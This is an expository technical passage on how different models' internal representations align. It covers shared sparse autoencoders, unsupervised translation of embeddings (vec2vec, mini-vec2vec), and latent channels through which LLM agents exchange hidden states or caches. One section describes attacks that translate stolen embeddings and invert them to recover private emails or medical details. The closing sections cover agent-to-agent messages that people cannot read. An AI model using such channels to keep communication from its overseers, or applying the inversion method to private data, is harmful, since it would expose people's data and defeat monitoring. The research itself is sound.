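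That explains the high scores at the ends better than the low ones in the middle. The use of separate models doesn't fully explain the low scores either, because Doshi and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers even between transformers trained separately on two artificial languages. The method may have lowered the middle scores. In the middle layers of the four transformers, two directions accounted for 98 to 99.8% of the variation between texts, so cosines there depend almost entirely on those two directions. A rotation can't shrink them to give the other directions more weight. The retrieval test for the linear maps also used cosines, so it may understate what the middle layers share.

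### One set of features for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used a far more flexible map and far more data. The researchers trained a single sparse autoencoder on four models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models share one dictionary of 32,768 features, but each has its own encoder to turn hidden states into features and its own decoder to turn features back into hidden states. Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers matched hidden states at about 4 million points where all four had processed the same stretch of text.

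At each point, the autoencoder keeps only the 128 strongest features. It learns to reconstruct each model's hidden state from that model's own features and from the other models' features. In half the training steps, a single model determines which features to keep, so that the autoencoder also works when only one model is running.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 83.1% for four separate autoencoders. Features computed from one model could also reconstruct another model's hidden states, explaining 75% of the variance on average.

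These figures come from layers about 85% of the way through each model. In a smaller, earlier version of the experiment, reconstruction across models explained 65% of the variance at the middle layers and 60% at the later ones. The middle layers of these four models evidently have plenty in common, which supports the view that the low scores in the five-model study came at least partly from its method. However, the two studies used different models.

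Some of the agreement between models comes from the training. When the researchers removed the reward for reconstructing other models, the variance explained across models fell from 60% to 4%. Better evidence comes from what the features respond to, since the training used no descriptions of them. For each of 90 features, the researchers compared four labels, each based only on one model's strongest examples. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of them. Most of these features responded to phrases or grammar, but 15 responded to abstract topics or patterns of discourse. The researchers had chosen the 90 largely from features whose activity already correlated across models, so the figure doesn't describe the whole dictionary.

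They also added new models without changing the dictionary, by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. One was Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different form of attention from the original four models. Its reconstructions were 97% as good as those of its own separate autoencoder. This alone is weak evidence of common structure, because the new encoder and decoder together have more than 100 million weights. The overlap in the passages that features responded to is better evidence. For a typical feature, 31 of its 50 strongest examples in held-out text were the same as in the original models.

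A feature can respond to the same passages in two models and still affect their output differently. To compare these effects, Ognev and colleagues added a feature's direction to each model's hidden states and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The typical overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. The agreement is probably higher than this, because translations counted as mismatches. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. But some features promoted unrelated tokens in every model.

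The researchers also strengthened 12 features while the models wrote text. Setting a feature to a strength typical of its best natural examples raised the share of passages containing its concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, while random features changed the share by at most 4 points. Doubling the strength raised the effect to between 30 and 42 points but made the text less coherent. The feature for geological layers worked in all four models, and those for religion and war reporting worked in three. A feature for the names of months reliably detected them but never made any of the models write about months. Matching features by what they respond to therefore doesn't ensure that a vector from one model will have the same effect in another.

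## Translating embeddings without any matched examples

Without matched examples, researchers have only two sets of vectors that two models computed from different texts. They can align the two spaces only by comparing their internal shapes. This makes translation harder, but a successful translation is also more informative because it depends on structure that both spaces already have.

### When the shape fixes the match

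If we remove the labels from model B's three vectors in the dog, puppy and tax example, there are six ways to pair them with model A's. We can score a pairing by multiplying each cosine in A by the cosine between the corresponding vectors in B and adding the three products. In the original example, puppy is 37 degrees from dog, and the cosines are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. In the last column of the table, puppy is 45 degrees from dog in both models, halfway between dog and tax.

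| Pairing | Score, puppy at 37 degrees | Score, puppy at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog and tax swapped | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Dog and puppy swapped | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Puppy and tax swapped | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| All three wrong (two ways) | 0.48 | 0.50 |

When puppy is at 37 degrees, the correct pairing scores highest and gives the quarter turn from A to B. But if puppy is at 45 degrees, dog and tax are interchangeable, so no amount of computation can distinguish the swapped pairing from the correct one.

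Real models never match perfectly, so the wrong pairing can score higher than the correct one instead of tying with it. If puppy is 44 degrees from dog in model A and 46 degrees from dog in model B, the correct pairing scores 0.9994 and the swapped one 1.0000. More words usually help. If both models also had "invoice" close to tax, and no word equally close to dog, dog and tax would no longer be interchangeable.

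Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) suggest in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* that alignment is more likely to succeed when a space has less symmetry. Their method rotates one network's vectors until the dense regions of the two spaces overlap as much as possible. They tested it by model stitching, using the rotation to connect pairs of identical networks. The combined network recognised 96.6% of handwritten digits, compared with 96.8% for a rotation fitted on 1,024 known pairs. For photographs in 100 categories, the figures were 31.2% and 34.5%. The method often still needed some known pairs for word vectors and for the embeddings of CLIP, the model that matches images to captions.

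Even if the geometry favours the correct match, finding it is hard because the number of possible pairings grows so fast. Three items can be paired in 6 ways and 20 items in about 2.4 quintillion. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, showed that matching items by their similarities alone is a quadratic assignment problem, a type of problem that quickly becomes too large to solve exactly. They matched small sets of images and words this way but describe large-scale matching as an open challenge.

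### Translating words without a dictionary

Researchers first made this work for single words. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) took static word vectors learned separately from each language's Wikipedia and looked for a rotation that would align translations. They used adversarial training, teaching a small network, the discriminator, to tell rotated vectors from real vectors of the other language while adjusting the rotation to make the discriminator fail. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the two clouds of vectors overlap, but words may still not line up with their translations.

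The adversarial step gave a rough fit, partly because rare words have less reliable vectors. Conneau and colleagues then picked frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, used these pairs as a dictionary, and fitted a new rotation with the Procrustes method.

They also changed how they looked up translations. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some vectors are close to a great many others, so they keep turning up as the nearest neighbour of unrelated words. To correct for these hubs, Conneau and colleagues replaced the cosine between a rotated word Wx and a candidate translation y with

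2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where r is a vector's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high r, which lowers its score.

On a standard English–Italian test, the method found the right translation for 66.2% of words, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary. To choose the best version of the map without a dictionary, Conneau and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity between 10,000 frequent words and their supposed translations. This average tracked the real accuracy well.

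Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the method on more languages. They compared it with a simple alternative that starts from words with the same spelling in both languages and then fits a rotation:

| From English to | No dictionary | Starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
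| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

A Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words gave no better result, so a lack of text did not explain the failures. But in about one run in ten, Greek, Finnish and Estonian did roughly as well as Turkish. The embedding spaces evidently had enough in common for a partial match, but the search usually failed to find it.

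The geometry was also less similar than the method assumes. Søgaard and colleagues took ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations and linked each word to its nearest neighbours. The two languages had the same pattern of links in only one sample. The method did much worse when the texts came from different domains or when different algorithms had produced the vectors. The original task was easier because it used Wikipedia, whose language editions cover many of the same subjects.

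### How vec2vec works

Whole texts are harder to match than words, because most common words have a translation but a sentence in one collection usually has no exact counterpart in another. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed vec2vec for this case in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They used one text-embedding model to embed a million 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia, and another model to embed a different million.

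Vec2vec consists of several small networks. An input adapter for each model (A₁ or A₂) converts that model's vectors into a common latent space. A shared network T processes them there, and an output adapter (B₁ or B₂) converts the result into a vector for one of the two models. The translation from model 1 to model 2 is therefore

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

Using B₁ instead of B₂ gives R₁(x), a reconstruction of the original vector. F₂ and R₂ do the same for vectors from model 2.

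Jha and colleagues trained these networks with four kinds of loss, and the three-word example helps explain why one is not enough. The adversarial loss works much as it does for words. Discriminators learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones in each model's space, and the two models' vectors from each other in the latent space, while the other networks learn to produce vectors that the discriminators misclassify. But the translator could send dog to B's vector for tax, puppy to B's vector for dog, and tax to B's vector for puppy. All three outputs would be real vectors from model B, so no discriminator could identify them as translations.

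The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between R₁(x) and x. It keeps the adapters from losing information on the way into the latent space and back. The cycle loss is the squared distance between F₂(F₁(x)) and x, so it is small when a vector translated into the other model's space and back ends up close to where it started. The scrambled translator can satisfy both losses if F₂ reverses the scrambling.

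The distance-preserving loss penalises translations that change the dot products between pairs of vectors. In the scrambled version, the dot product for dog and puppy changes from 0.8 to 0, so this loss is high. But if puppy were at 45 degrees, a translator that only swapped dog and tax would satisfy all four losses.

In practice, vec2vec needed all its losses. For one pair of models, top-1 retrieval was 0.91 with all of them, and fell to 0.00 when Jha and colleagues removed any one of the distance-preserving loss, the cycle loss or the latent-space adversarial loss.

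### Where vec2vec succeeded and failed

The main tests used five text-embedding models with 109 to 278 million parameters. Three of them (GTE, E5 and Stella) have BERT as their backbone, the pretrained network on which a model is built. GTR's backbone is T5 and Granite's is RoBERTa. The table compares vec2vec with a baseline that leaves the vectors unchanged. Jha and colleagues trained every translator on Natural Questions, including those they tested on tweets and medical records.

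| Test texts | Candidates | Different backbones: vec2vec | Different backbones: unchanged | Same backbone: vec2vec | Same backbone: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.53–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.01–0.60 | 0.00 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

The numbers are ranges of top-1 retrieval accuracy across model pairs. In 14 of the 20 translation directions, the models had different backbones, and the unchanged vectors were useless for retrieval. Vec2vec's scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on new passages are the strongest evidence, since guessing would find the right vector about once in 8,192 attempts.

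The other six directions are between models built on BERT. Their unchanged vectors already matched almost perfectly, probably because the models inherited much of their coordinate system from the same network. High scores for these pairs are therefore little evidence of how well vec2vec works. On medical records, translating from GTE to E5 lowered top-1 retrieval from 0.98 with unchanged vectors to 0.54.

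The medical records use vocabulary that rarely appears in Natural Questions, and results for models with different backbones were much worse on them. In two directions, the correct record ranked first only about 1% of the time. The translations still contained some information, because the correct record ranked about 1,000th or 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th for a random order.

Results for CLIP varied even more. Jha and colleagues used CLIP to embed text passages and translated between its space and those of the other models. Top-1 retrieval was 0.72 from CLIP to Granite but 0.00 in both directions between CLIP and GTE, with average ranks near chance. They also translated image captions from Granite's space into CLIP's and searched for the matching photo among 5,000. The correct photo was in the top 16 results for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when they embedded the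 captions directly with CLIP.

A larger and newer model gave better results. In translation between GTE and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the correct match ranked first among 1,024 candidates 92% of the time in one direction and 88% in the other.

Cosine similarity is a less useful measure here. Jha and colleagues mention translations with a cosine as high as 0.96 in their introduction, but the highest average in their tables is 0.92. For translations from GTR to GTE, vec2vec averaged 0.87, but a standard matching method reached 0.85 while retrieving almost none of the right texts. Dar points out that a model's vectors tend to share a large component, their average, which makes up roughly 30 to 70% of their length. A translation that gets only this component right can have a high cosine even if it contains no information about the particular text.

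Vec2vec also needed a lot of data. Jha and colleagues kept a million vectors from GTR and varied the number from GTE:

| GTE vectors used in training | Top-1 retrieval |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.85 |
| 500,000 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 |

Results also depended on the random starting weights. For a pair of models with the same backbone, 14 of 15 training runs reached a top-1 score of at least 0.80, compared with only 3 of 15 for a pair with different backbones. Jha and colleagues therefore reported the best of several runs. The good runs show that a translation exists and that the method can find it, but the reported scores overstate what a single run is likely to achieve. Someone without the correct matches would also need another way to recognise a good run.

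### A rotation found by matching clusters

Dar's method, mini-vec2vec, avoids adversarial training. It assumes that a rotation or reflection is nearly enough to translate between models, and finds one in four steps:

1. Subtract each model's average vector and scale all vectors to length 1. Then divide each model's vectors into 20 clusters, which should correspond to common topics.
2. Match the clusters of the two models by how similar they are to one another.
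3. Describe each text by its cosines to the matched cluster centres, and pair it with the average of the 50 texts from the other model that have the most similar descriptions. Fit a rotation on these approximate pairs.
4. Apply the rotation, pair each vector with its new nearest neighbours, fit the rotation again, and repeat.

Step 2 is the three-word puzzle with 20 items. If S_A(i, j) is the cosine between clusters i and j in model A, and π(i) is the cluster in model B that a pairing assigns to cluster i, the method looks for the pairing that maximises

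Σᵢ Σⱼ S_A(i, j) S_B(π(i), π(j))

The matching algorithm can't check every pairing, so it starts with one and keeps swapping clusters while the score improves. It repeats this 30 times and keeps the best result. Because the clusters depend partly on chance, Dar also ran the clustering and matching 30 times and combined the resulting descriptions of each text, so that a few bad matches would have little effect.

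The averaging in step 3 deals with the lack of exact counterparts. A passage about the rules of cricket may have no counterpart in the other collection, but the average of 50 passages about cricket and other sports should be close to where a counterpart would be. After the repeated fitting in step 4, the method makes one more correction based on 500 smaller clusters.

Dar tested this on the same five models, also using Natural Questions. With only about 26,000 training passages per model, top-1 retrieval was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all 20 directions, again among 8,192 candidates. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas most vec2vec runs took one to seven days on a graphics processor. The results varied little across three runs.

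The method often converged on a worse solution for GTR and GTE, so Dar used 30 clusters for that pair instead of 20. Some later runs from GTR to GTE still failed, but they reached a top-1 score of about 0.90. This kind of adjustment is easier for a researcher who can check the answers than for someone who has no matched texts.

Mini-vec2vec is better evidence of similar geometry than vec2vec because it relies on rotations, which can't bend or stretch a space as vec2vec's networks can. Dar relaxed this restriction slightly by averaging successive rotations, but the final map is still linear. Such a restricted map can identify one passage among thousands without any known pairs, which means that these five models arrange Wikipedia text in very similar ways.

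In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) grouped pairs of texts by their distance in one embedding model and checked whether a second model gave similar distances. The correlation was above 0.8 for nearby texts on one dataset, but close to zero for distant texts. This is hard to reconcile with mini-vec2vec, whose first match between clusters depends on similarities between broad topics, which are far apart. One possible explanation is that unrelated texts are all about equally far from each other, so most of the remaining variation is noise. A cluster centre averages over about 1,300 texts, which would remove much of that noise.

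Chen and colleagues' method starts with 15 to 30 known pairs and finds more by using distances to nearby known pairs, instead of relying on long distances. With 15 pairs, it found over 90% of the matching texts in a collection of financial questions that models from Mistral and OpenAI had embedded. Someone who can obtain even a few matched texts may not need a fully unsupervised method.

### Tests on images, languages and brains

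In November 2026, Yin, Mao and colleagues independently compared both methods on a harder task in *From Pairwise to Collective*. They tried to match seven vision models with three text models, using about 41,000 images and 41,000 captions of other images. They ran each of the 21 pairs five times. For each test image, they calculated the share of captions that ranked above the correct one. This share is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for chance. They counted a run as a failure if the average share was above 0.05.

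| Method | Average share | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 of 105 |
| Mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 of 105 |
| An earlier method that matches individual items and fits a rotation | 0.146 | 68 of 105 |
| The same method after combining models | 0.010 | 0 of 105 |
| A rotation fitted on known pairs | 0.004 | 0 of 105 |

The result is compatible with the findings for text, because vision and language models resemble each other much less than two language models do, and 41,000 items may be too few for vec2vec. Mini-vec2vec had worked with fewer texts, so too little data is a less convincing explanation for its failures. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that these methods exploit a universal geometry shared by every kind of model.

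The successful method in the table uses additional information. Yin and colleagues gave all seven vision models the same images and all three text models the same captions, so they knew which vectors belonged together within each group. They combined each group into one space, then searched for a single rotation between the two spaces without any matched images and captions. Combining the models made the geometry of the two spaces more similar, with a CKA of 0.73 compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for individual pairs, and made the search less dependent on its starting point. The choice of search method also mattered, since mini-vec2vec still failed in 94 of 105 runs on the combined spaces.

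The same approach worked well across languages. Using five English and five Chinese text models, with different TED talk sentences for each language, it found the correct Chinese sentence for 89.5% of the English ones. A rotation fitted on known translations found 92.9%.

The method did no better than chance at matching X-rays and other medical images with their captions, or molecules with their descriptions. The average share was 0.51 for the images and 0.52 for the molecules, whereas maps fitted on known pairs reduced it to 0.15 and 0.06. A better search would not have helped, because the method gave the wrong maps a higher score than the maps fitted on known pairs. This is the same problem as in the example with puppy at 44 and 46 degrees, on a larger scale.

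A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a correct map. Yin and colleagues found that it was more reliable to check whether other pairs of models support the same matches. They tested this on 161 maps for the photographs and captions, 124 of which had failed. Given one failed and one successful map, agreement with other models identified the successful one 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the method's own score. The level of agreement that indicates success differed between datasets, so the check doesn't yet have a single pass mark.

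Mini-vec2vec has also worked on brain recordings. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used fMRI data from eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. For each person, they trained a separate network to give similar embeddings to repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then looked for rotations that map one person's embeddings onto another's, using no photograph that more than one person had seen.

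The researchers generated ten candidate rotations for each direction and chose among them by checking whether translating from one person to a second and then to a third gave the same result as translating directly from the first to the third. They tested the chosen rotations on 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. Top-1 retrieval accuracy averaged 0.78, and rose to 0.82 when they combined the rotations into one common space. It was 0.88 with known pairs, and chance was 0.002.

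Unlike the conversation studies, this comparison between brains doesn't need a language model as a reference. But it concerns vision rather than language. The researchers also used the same type of network and the same training objective for every person, which may account for some of the similarity, and the recordings were of unusually high quality. One of the three researchers, Rishi Jha, had worked on vec2vec, so this is not an independent replication.

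### Recovering text from translated vectors

Many companies keep databases of document embeddings for search. If someone steals the vectors but not the documents, they may still recover some of the text. Inversion tools do this by generating text whose embedding is close to a given vector, but they need access to the model that produced the embeddings. With vec2vec, an attacker without that access can translate the stolen vectors into the embedding space of a model they do have and run the inversion tool there.

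Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from the energy company Enron. They gave GPT-4o each original email and its reconstruction, and asked whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For the best pair of models, the answer was yes for 80% of the emails. In a similar test on tweets, the highest figure was 67%.

These figures count a reconstruction as a success if it got any detail right, so they don't measure how much of the text the attack recovered. For an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval, the reconstruction mentioned an "upcoming expense statement" and a garbled date. Another reconstruction identified complaints about Enron but misspelled the company's name. A vague sentence about business could also match many office emails by luck, and comparing reconstructions with the wrong emails would show how often this happens. With only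 50 emails, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and other pairs of models did worse.

The researchers also tested whether they could infer facts about a text from its translated vector without reconstructing the text. For each medical record, they took the 10 disease descriptions, out of 2,673, that were closest to the translated vector and checked whether at least one applied to the patient. Between models with different backbones, this succeeded for 9 to 36% of records, compared with 3 to 20% for untranslated vectors. In two of the 14 directions, translation gave no improvement. With the original vectors and the model that produced them, the success rate was 76 to 100%, so most of the medical information in the embeddings was not usable after translation.

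An attacker who can use the original model can recover much more. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained an inversion tool specifically for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It reproduced 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capitalization and surrounding spaces. They caution that the results apply to one attack and a particular selection of texts.

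Vec2vec therefore matters most when the attacker doesn't know which model produced the vectors or can't use it. Keeping the model secret still makes an attack harder, but a company can't count on it to keep the documents private. The poor results for medical records may also underestimate the risk. Jha and colleagues trained their translators on Wikipedia text, whereas someone who stole a large medical database could train on its vectors and on embeddings of public medical text. Mini-vec2vec would reduce the computation each attempt needs, although nobody has yet shown that it works in this situation. Elaasar and Lopes recommend that organisations assess the risk of inversion and control access to stored embeddings. These precautions make sense whether or not an attacker would need to translate the embeddings first.

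## Sending internal states from one model to another

Many AI systems divide a task among several LLMs, which developers call agents. One agent might draft a plan, another carry it out, and a third check the result. They usually send each other ordinary text. Latent communication replaces the text with vectors that the receiving model uses directly.

### What a sampled word leaves out

An LLM uses its last hidden state to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then samples one according to those probabilities. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.7 and "puppy" 0.3. If the model writes "dog", a reader can't tell that "puppy" was also likely.

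Liu estimates that a single token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it takes up more than 40,000 bits of storage. Longer messages can carry more. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the message has K of them, the limit is

K log₂ V

bits. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates this for 64 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000. The result is roughly 1,101 bits, however much information the hidden states contain.

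These figures compare capacity, not useful information. The sender could use a few more tokens to write "probably a dog, possibly a puppy". A receiver that has to choose among four answers needs only two bits. If it has read the same question as the sender, it may also be able to work out much of the sender's hidden state. Only experiments can show whether the discarded information matters.

### Embeddings, hidden states and caches

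Liu's survey compares 18 works by what the sender transmits, which parts of the two models correspond, and how the receiver combines the message with its own computation.

CIPHER, which Pham and colleagues introduced in 2023, sends an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pᵥeᵥ

With model A's vectors from the three-word example, probabilities of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for puppy give a weighted average of (0.94, 0.18), a point between the two words' vectors. The receiver takes this average as input in place of a token's embedding. CIPHER needs no training, but both models must use the same embedding table. The average can also mislead the receiver. For example, an even split between dog and tax gives (0.5, 0.5), which points within about 8 degrees of puppy, even though the sender gave puppy no probability. This should happen less often in spaces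 with thousands of dimensions.

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, pause the receiving model at an intermediate layer, combine its hidden state with one from the sending model, for example by adding them, and let the receiver continue. This adds no parameters, but it makes sense only if the two models' hidden states are already compatible.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, which sends a whole sequence of hidden states. The sender writes a plan, and Interlat collects the last-layer hidden state for each token. A small trained network, the adapter, processes these vectors and inserts them among the receiver's input embeddings. Du and colleagues also train the receiver.

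Other systems send a key-value cache, which stores what a transformer needs to remember about the text so far. In each layer, the model calculates two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a new token, it also calculates a query q and compares it with the keys. The weight of token j is

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of entries in a key. The layer then mixes the values in proportion to these weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of calculating them again. A receiver that starts with the sender's cache can use the sender's text as if it had read that text itself.

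*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Zou, Yang and colleagues, introduced LatentMAS. Each agent first generates "latent thoughts" by feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of sampling a word. It then passes its whole key-value cache to the next agent, a copy of the same model. KVComm sends the cache from selected layers only. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) trains a converter so that the sender and receiver can be different models.

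| System | What the sender transmits | Where it enters the receiver | What needs training | Must the models match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Average of token embeddings | Input | Nothing | Same embedding table |
| Communicating Activations | One hidden state | Intermediate layer | Nothing | Compatible hidden states |
| Interlat | A hidden state for each token of a plan | Input | Adapter and receiver | No |
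| LatentMAS | Cache from all layers | In front of the receiver's cache | Nothing | Yes |
| KVComm | Cache from selected layers | In front of the receiver's cache | Nothing, but choosing layers takes examples | Yes |
| C2C | Cache from all layers | Merged with the receiver's cache | Converter | No |

### Comparisons with text

Ramesh and Li report that sending internal states instead of text improved performance by up to 27% with less than a quarter of the computation. The 27% is the best result across their tasks, so it doesn't indicate the typical gain.

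Du and colleagues tested Interlat on Alfworld, a simulated household in which an agent has 20 steps to complete a task. One model supplied a plan and the other acted on it. The table shows success rates for a receiver with 7 billion parameters:

| What the receiver gets | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for the plan | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The plan as text, after fine-tuning on full plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
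| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |

The hidden states beat text by 3.3 points on seen tasks but only 0.5 on unseen ones, which is within the variation between runs. With a much smaller receiver, the advantage on unseen tasks was 6.7 points. On a mathematics benchmark, text did better overall, with 38.4% correct against 36.9%. Du and colleagues emphasise the hardest problems, where hidden states scored 15.8% and text 15.1%. They suggest that hidden states keep several lines of reasoning open, but a 0.7-point difference is weak support for that.

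LatentMAS's developers also report a modest advantage, an average gain of 2.8% over a text-based version across nine benchmarks. For the Qwen3 models and tasks that other researchers later re-examined, the reported differences ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 2.3. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found that removing the transfer between agents did not reduce performance on mathematical and scientific reasoning, and sometimes improved it. In code generation, the latent system beat a single agent, but agents that exchanged text did much better than either.

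*Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) set out to show that models hold information they can't easily express in text. Wenzel used sparse autoencoders to list the features active in a model before and after a round trip through text. The text version lost 88% of the original features and had different ones in their place. A simple classifier also identified concepts with 99.4% accuracy from the sparse features, compared with 80.4% from the text channel.

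The latent channel preserved far more information than text, but it performed only as well as text on problems involving concepts in different languages. Adding latent features to a text message didn't help either. Wenzel concludes that the features lost in text mostly or entirely describe surface form, such as wording. Harder tasks might give a different result.

### Does the receiver need the right message?

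A receiving model can improve after getting a message even if it doesn't use the message's content. The message may give it more material to compute with, or change its behaviour in some general way. Researchers can test for this by swapping in a message that the same sender produced for a different problem.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, used such swaps to split the effect of a LatentMAS message in two:

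right − none = (other − none) + (right − other)

When one model sends its internal states to another as a message, the receiver's gain in accuracy can be split into the effect of having any such message and the effect of having the right one. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 15 points. A message about a different problem raised its accuracy by 8.3 points, and the right message added another 6.7.

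On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the same model lost one point overall, because receiving any message lowered its score by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the estimates were that receiving a message raised the score and the right content lowered it. These results come from only 100 and 60 problems, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

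Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger test. They first built a task that the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender saw four invented pairs, such as "invyqqz" with the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver saw only a signal word and had to choose which of the four names went with it. They replaced the cache in several ways and collected 1,500 answers for each:

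| Cache given to the receiver | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right example | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| From another example | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| From pairs that can't answer the question | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| All zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

LatentMAS clearly transmits facts. When the receiver was given a cache from another example, it mostly followed the wrong pairs. About 64% of its answers matched the other example's solution, so it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The result also held for other models and when the sender read short paragraphs instead of lists. The receiver also scored 100% when the pairs were in its own prompt, so the task shows that the channel works but can't show that it is better than text.

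KVComm transmitted a little of the factual information, and Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer through C2C. *Latent Cache Flow* offers a possible reason. C2C translates caches token by token and requires both models to have the same context, but in this test the sender had facts that the receiver lacked. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version of C2C and caution that their result doesn't invalidate its reported benchmark gains.

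They then ran LatentMAS on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver had the question and could solve it alone. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.7% whether it received the right cache or one from another problem. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and benchmarks, they ruled out a difference as large as 2.8 points, LatentMAS's reported advantage over text. For another model family, they found no advantage but had too little evidence to rule out one of that size.

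On medical exam questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using a different question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver evidently needed a cache in the usual format, but it hardly mattered whether the cache came from the right question. A comparison with an empty or damaged message can therefore greatly overstate how much content a channel transmits.

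In the larger test, the content effect for the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K was 1.5 points, compared with 5.2 in Zhang and Emu's smaller test. Both results suggest that content can matter somewhat even when the receiver has the question, but the larger sample suggests the effect is small. A private cache is much more valuable when the sender has information the receiver lacks.

### Saved computation

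Latent communication can also save time, even when it gives agents no more information than text would. With text, the sender has to generate the message one token at a time, and the receiver has to process it again. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that LatentMAS generates far fewer tokens than text-based systems and runs much faster.

RelayCaching, another system in Liu's survey, provides this benefit without sending richer content. Its agents still write text, but when one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt, the second agent reuses most of the cache from the first. The second agent receives the same words but can start its answer up to 4.7 times sooner.

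Sending a cache takes time too. Liu's condition for a net saving is

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

where S is the size of the message and B the speed of the connection. The other terms on the right are the time needed to set up the transfer, convert the vectors and insert them. Suppose a model has 36 layers, and each key and value has 1,024 numbers of two bytes. The cache then takes up about 147 kilobytes per token, or 147 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. Sending it takes about 0.12 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, but 12 seconds at 100 megabits per second. If the cache saves two seconds of computation, it is worth sending only over the faster connection.

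Du and colleagues report that Interlat can be up to 24 times faster, but this is relative to its own full-length messages, not to text. Those messages take 9.2 seconds because the sender still generates its entire plan token by token. A message of eight vectors takes 0.39 seconds, or 0.20 seconds from a sender trained to produce short messages. With the trained sender's messages, the receiver succeeded on 66.4% of seen tasks and 60.5% of unseen ones. Without any message, it succeeded on about 62% of both, so the short messages gave no benefit on unseen tasks.

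### Training a channel for one task

Interlat's results depend heavily on training the receiver to use the information in the hidden states. Without the adapter, the receiver completed only about 4% of tasks. Du and colleagues also rewarded the receiver for making different predictions when it got a message from the wrong task. Without this reward, its success on seen tasks fell from 70.5% to 58.8%, because it learned to ignore the message.

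Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, trained channels between diffusion language models, which start with a partly masked text and revise it over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They left the language models unchanged and trained an adapter for each task. Each message was four vectors of 128 numbers.

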